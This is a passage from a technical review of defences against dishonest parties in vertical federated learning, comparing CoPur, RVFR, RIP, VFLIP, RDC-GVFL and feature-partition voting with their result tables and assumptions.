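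Counting dimensions suggests that exact recovery wasn't guaranteed in the paper's own experiments. In one, four parties each sent 60 numbers and the autoencoder's code had 150. If the decoder uses all 150 dimensions, it can hold two parties' blocks fixed, which uses 120 of them, and still vary the other two. Then v is non-zero in only two blocks, and the smaller can't outweigh the larger, so the condition fails for a single corrupted party. In the other experiment, ten parties each sent 32 numbers and the code again had 150. By the same argument, the decoder can hold four blocks fixed and vary the other six, so the guarantee can't cover every set of three corrupted parties.

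Real embeddings may occupy fewer dimensions than the code allows, and an attacker may not find the worst case. CoPur can therefore work without the guarantee, but the evidence that it does comes from its test results.

### CoPur's results

The first dataset, ExtraSensory, is divided among the same ten phone and watch parties as in the feature-flipping tests. The models were trained on 1,721 recordings of one person and tested on 465 more. The second dataset, NUS-WIDE, contains images and their tags, divided among four parties. Two parties hold measurements of the image, and the other two hold 500 tags each. The classifier chooses among five labels, such as water or animal.

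In the perturbation attack, one party repeatedly adjusts its embedding along the gradient towards a chosen wrong label, with no limit on the size of the perturbation. The attacker knows the top model and the honest parties' embeddings. ExtraSensory has only two classes, so forcing the wrong label there is the same as a non-targeted attack. In the flipping attack, one party reverses its embedding and multiplies it by 10. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

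| Dataset and attack | No defence | Projection | Randomised ablation | Adversarial training | CoPur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExtraSensory, no attack | 83.5 | 86.2 | 82.2 | 84.9 | 85.7 |
| Two of ten missing | 78.9 | 81.5 | 82.4 | 82.3 | 82.2 |
| One flipped | 69.6 | 75.0 | 69.7 | 78.9 | 82.6 |
| One flipped, two missing | 60.1 | 68.8 | 69.8 | 68.7 | 80.1 |
| One perturbed | 40.4 | 53.6 | 59.6 | 19.8 | 79.0 |
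| One perturbed, two missing | 25.2 | 65.6 | 61.0 | 10.7 | 71.6 |
| NUS-WIDE, one of four flipped | 68.4 | 64.3 | 77.2 | 80.8 | 82.1 |
| One flipped, one missing | 61.7 | 52.1 | 73.6 | 69.2 | 74.1 |
| One perturbed | 4.5 | 81.3 | 65.3 | 8.0 | 83.7 |
| One perturbed, one missing | 4.2 | 70.7 | 60.9 | 4.6 | 71.8 |

Randomised ablation trains the top model on random subsets of parties and takes a majority vote over many subsets at inference. Two other baselines add random noise to the embeddings and take a vote. Against most attacks, they did little better than using no defence.

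CoPur's clearest advantage is against false embeddings on ExtraSensory. A single dishonest party, which reports the time of day, cut the unprotected model's accuracy by more than half, and CoPur recovered most of the loss. In the same test, adversarial training did worse than no defence. It usually relies on perturbations being small, but these had no size limit.

In three ExtraSensory tests with missing features alone, CoPur beat randomised ablation by 4 to 5 points in two and was about level with it in the third, which is shown in the table. Randomised ablation resembles the party-wise dropout used for ordinary absence. CoPur never led simple projection by more than a point in these tests, and under perturbation on NUS-WIDE it led by only one or two points. Some ExtraSensory results also varied widely between runs. With one party perturbed and two missing, the 6-point gap between CoPur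 and projection is uncertain because their standard deviations were 9 and 6.6 points.

Liu, Xie and colleagues also increased the number of parties that flipped their embeddings. CoPur's accuracy stayed high when three of the ten parties did so and fell noticeably with four. Four flipped embeddings would be tolerable if all ten were otherwise identical, so the sensors are evidently less redundant than that.

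### What purification takes for granted

#### Clean training

CoPur assumes clean training, which is more realistic for sensors with one owner than for separate firms. Liu, Xie and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious firm in vertical federated learning would probably attack during training too. The autoencoder would then learn what a normal embedding looks like partly from the attacker's embeddings.

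Suppose the retailer flips its embeddings for a random tenth of the training customers. The autoencoder may learn that both (0.4, 0.7, 0.6) and (0.4, −0.7, 0.6) are normal, and at inference the flipped version would pass unchanged. The retailer would lose some influence, because the top model would learn to rely on its embeddings a little less. But the model would still learn to rely on them, because the embeddings for the other nine-tenths of customers would be unflipped.

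#### Honest exceptions

Purification can also remove correct information. A customer may have a healthy balance and a paid phone bill, but the retailer sees that the customer has suddenly stopped buying anything except basic food, and correctly contributes −0.7. The bank receives the same three numbers as in the flipping attack and replaces −0.7 with 0.7. No method that uses only these embeddings can distinguish the two cases.

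The effect of feature recovery on accuracy depends on the data. On ExtraSensory, purification slightly raised accuracy when there was no attack, probably because it removed ordinary sensor noise. On NUS-WIDE with four parties, RVFR lowered main-task accuracy from 86.4% to 83.5%.

#### Two parties

RVFR's recovery theorem requires a strict majority of honest parties. CoPur's requires that corrupted blocks make up less than half of those that arrive. With two parties, neither theorem applies if one is an attacker, yet two is the usual number in benchmarks, including VFLAIR's main attack tests.

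RVFR nevertheless reduced a backdoor's success rate from 99.3% to 9.5% in a two-party test, with almost no loss of main-task accuracy. With four parties, the rate fell from 49.3% to 3.6%. The theorem can't explain the two-party result. More likely, stage 2 treated the few poisoned samples as outliers, which wouldn't help against a party that corrupts most of its samples.

Unlike a neutral server, a bank that supplies features itself knows that its own block is honest, so it can break the tie by trusting its own data. But the repaired embedding then gives the bank no new information, as with any estimate of a missing party's features made from the bank's own data.

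### Corruption that stays on the surface

Cho, Han and colleagues (2024), in *RIP*, object that CoPur can't remove corruption that lies close to the surface. Their example is LR-BA, a targeted attack in which the attacker averages its own embeddings for the class it wants to imitate, then adjusts the average using a model it has trained to infer labels. The false embedding looks like a genuine one from a different customer. If the autoencoder can reproduce it alongside the honest blocks, CoPur has no basis for changing it. Cho and colleagues found CoPur vulnerable to LR-BA in most of their scenarios.

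Their remedy tests each party separately. The server trains a masked autoencoder to predict hidden blocks from visible ones. At inference, the server hides one party's block, predicts it from the others, and uses the prediction error as an anomaly score. If the score is too high, the server replaces the block with the prediction. This checks whether a block fits the same customer's other blocks, which is stricter than checking whether the autoencoder can reproduce the combination.

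Cho and colleagues tested RIP with one attacker among four parties and several among eight, on three image datasets and two financial ones. For single attackers, they report that accuracy under attack was on average 18 times what it was without a defence. That ratio is a poor measure of how well the defended model worked, because a rise from 0.5% to 9% and a rise from 5% to 90% are both 18-fold. A few cases in which the undefended accuracy was close to zero can also greatly raise the average.

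#### Voting on each party

RIP adapts a backdoor defence that *VFLIP* (Cho, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes in more detail. VFLIP predicts each party's block from every other party's block in turn, so with N parties each block receives N − 1 scores. A score more than 2 or 2.5 standard deviations above the average error in training counts as a vote against the block. If a block receives more than N/2 votes, the server removes it, then reconstructs all the blocks from those that remain.

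With three attackers among eight parties, the attackers can't get an honest party's block removed by themselves, because removal takes five votes. But if each attacker's block looks normal to the other two attackers, all five honest parties must vote against it to remove it. With two parties, VFLIP can never remove a block, because a block can receive only one vote and removal takes more than one.

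In tests with at least four parties, VFLIP cut the average success rate of two backdoor attacks from 84.4% to 7.57%. It lowered ordinary accuracy by 2 to 3 points on average with four parties and 3 to 6 with eight. The paper's tests include neither non-targeted attacks nor CoPur.

### Using labels in place of a majority

In *A Robust Detection and Correction Framework for GNN-based Vertical Federated Learning*, Yang, Fan and colleagues argue that CoPur doesn't suit graph models. Its autoencoder treats each sample's embedding as independent of the others, but in a graph model a customer's embedding depends partly on the customer's neighbours.

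The RDC-GVFL method looks for the dishonest party once, after training and before the model is deployed. The server asks every party for embeddings of some customers whose labels it knows. It then calculates each party's Shapley value, a measure from game theory that averages how much a participant adds to every possible group of the others. A group's value is 1 if the top model classifies the customer correctly from that group's embeddings, and 0 otherwise.

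In the two-party running example, the bank's 0.4 gives the right answer by itself. The retailer's flipped −0.7 gives the wrong answer, both alone and combined with the bank's 0.4. The bank adds 1 to the empty group and 0 to the retailer, so its Shapley value is 0.5. The retailer adds 0 to the empty group and −1 to the bank, so its Shapley value is −0.5. The server sums these values over all test customers and flags the party with the lowest total.

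From then on, the server ignores new embeddings from the accused party. For each new customer, it finds the training customer whose embeddings from the other parties are most similar, and uses the embedding the accused party sent for that training customer.

This works with two parties because the method uses known labels, rather than a majority vote, to identify the party at fault. In tests on three networks of academic papers, with two to four parties and a separate server, it identified the attacker in 78% to 100% of cases. It was correct every time when the attacker sent flipped embeddings or none. The table gives percentage accuracy for two parties on Cora, one of the three networks.

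| Attack | No defence | Accused party discarded | RDC-GVFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.1 | 54.1 | 70.9 |
| Gaussian noise | 69.9 | 53.0 | 70.8 |
| Graph-Fraudster | 67.8 | 53.0 | 70.8 |
| Missing features | 53.0 | 53.0 | 70.8 |
| Flipped features | 20.5 | 53.0 | 70.8 |

The defence gives about the same accuracy under every attack because it no longer uses the attacker's embeddings. It also lowers accuracy by 9 points when every party is honest, because the server always accuses the party with the lowest total. The defence raises average accuracy against flipping if the chance of an attack is above about 15%, but against noise only if the chance is above 90%. Accusing a party only when its total is negative would probably avoid much of the loss when every party is honest.

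Yang and colleagues also tested a version of Krum that discards the party whose embeddings are furthest from the others'. Without an attack, its accuracy on Cora was 53.8%, which supports the argument that distances between different parties' embeddings mean little.

The method assumes clean training and a single attacker that behaves the same way throughout. A retailer that suspects a test can send true embeddings until the test is over. The bank could make this harder by mixing customers with known outcomes into its ordinary queries.

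### Voting instead of repairing

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2024), in *Provable Robustness against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, limit how far a false feature can spread instead of trying to correct it. Their method, feature partition aggregation, divides the features into separate groups, trains one small model on each group, and takes a vote. A corrupted feature can change at most one vote. If the winning label has c₁ votes and the runner-up c₂, no attacker can change the result by corrupting r or fewer features, where

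r = ⌊(c₁ − c₂ − t)/2⌋

and t is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise. With seven models and a vote of 5 to 2, r = 1. One changed vote makes it 4 to 3, and a second reverses it.

The certificate is stronger than CoPur's because the server can compute it for every prediction by counting votes, and because it holds even if the attacker altered the same features for every customer throughout training. It assumes nothing about correlated features, and the only requirement on the training data is that the labels are genuine.

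However, the certificate covers a number of features, while a dishonest retailer controls all of its features. On Weather, a table with 128 features, the median certificate was 4 features. This means that for at least half of the test cases, the prediction was correct to within 3 °C and would remain so however any 4 features were changed. A retailer with half of the columns would control 64. To get a useful guarantee, the bank would have to give each party its own model, so that r is the number of parties. Hammoudeh and Lowd didn't test this arrangement. They used Weather and Ames, a table of house prices, as stand-ins for vertical data.

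Larger certificates cost accuracy, because more groups mean fewer features for each model:

| Dataset | Median certificate | Accuracy | Larger median certificate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 pixels | 96.1% | 12 pixels | 87.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 pixels | 75.0% | 13 pixels | 62.4% |
| Weather | 1 feature | 85.3% | 4 features | 76.1% |
| Ames | 1 feature | 84.6% | 3 features | 65.5% |

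Models that only vote also can't learn from combinations of features in different groups. In the tests by Valdeira and colleagues, such a vote scored about 3 points below the standard joint model on complete images. The loss could be much larger where one party holds the decisive fact, as the credit bureau does in the earlier example. The other parties would outvote it 4 to 1, and the certificate would then guarantee that no single party could change the wrong answer.

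With two parties, the vote gives a one-sided guarantee. If the bank treats a tie as a refusal, a dishonest retailer can't by itself get a loan approved when both parties' true data point to a default, but it can block any loan. This may suit a bank worried about fraud, but it doesn't protect against an attacker who wants good customers refused.

### Attackers who know the defence

CoPur's perturbation attack follows the gradient of the top model, and its formula omits the purification step. An attacker who knew about CoPur could look for the block that does the most damage after purification. There appears to be no published test of CoPur against such an attacker, and *Robust Federated Inference* (2025) notes that the robustness of federated inference has received limited attention.

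In the three-party example, if the honest parties' weights add up to 1.0 and the retailer's is 0.7, the server recovers z = 1 whatever the retailer sends, so the retailer gains nothing by knowing the method. If the honest weights add up to 0.6, the retailer controls the result completely. An informed attacker is therefore most dangerous where the recovery condition fails, and nobody has measured where that happens in a trained system.

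*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) examines defences that use diffusion models to clean perturbed images before classifying them. An attacker who computed perturbations through one such purifier, which took 2.3 minutes per image, could make them survive others of the same family. The result doesn't transfer directly to CoPur, because diffusion purifiers don't exploit clean blocks as CoPur does. But it shows that a purifier's success against attacks designed without considering it is weak evidence that it will withstand attacks designed around it.

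VFLIP is an exception because Cho and colleagues tested it against attackers who knew how it worked. In the last pass over the training data, these attackers added their trigger to samples of other classes so that the masked autoencoder would learn to treat it as normal. This made the backdoor slightly more successful against VFLIP, but it also weakened the link between the trigger and the chosen label, and the attack became much less effective when there was no defence. A non-targeted attacker does not need this link, so it could probably mislead the autoencoder with less loss of effectiveness.
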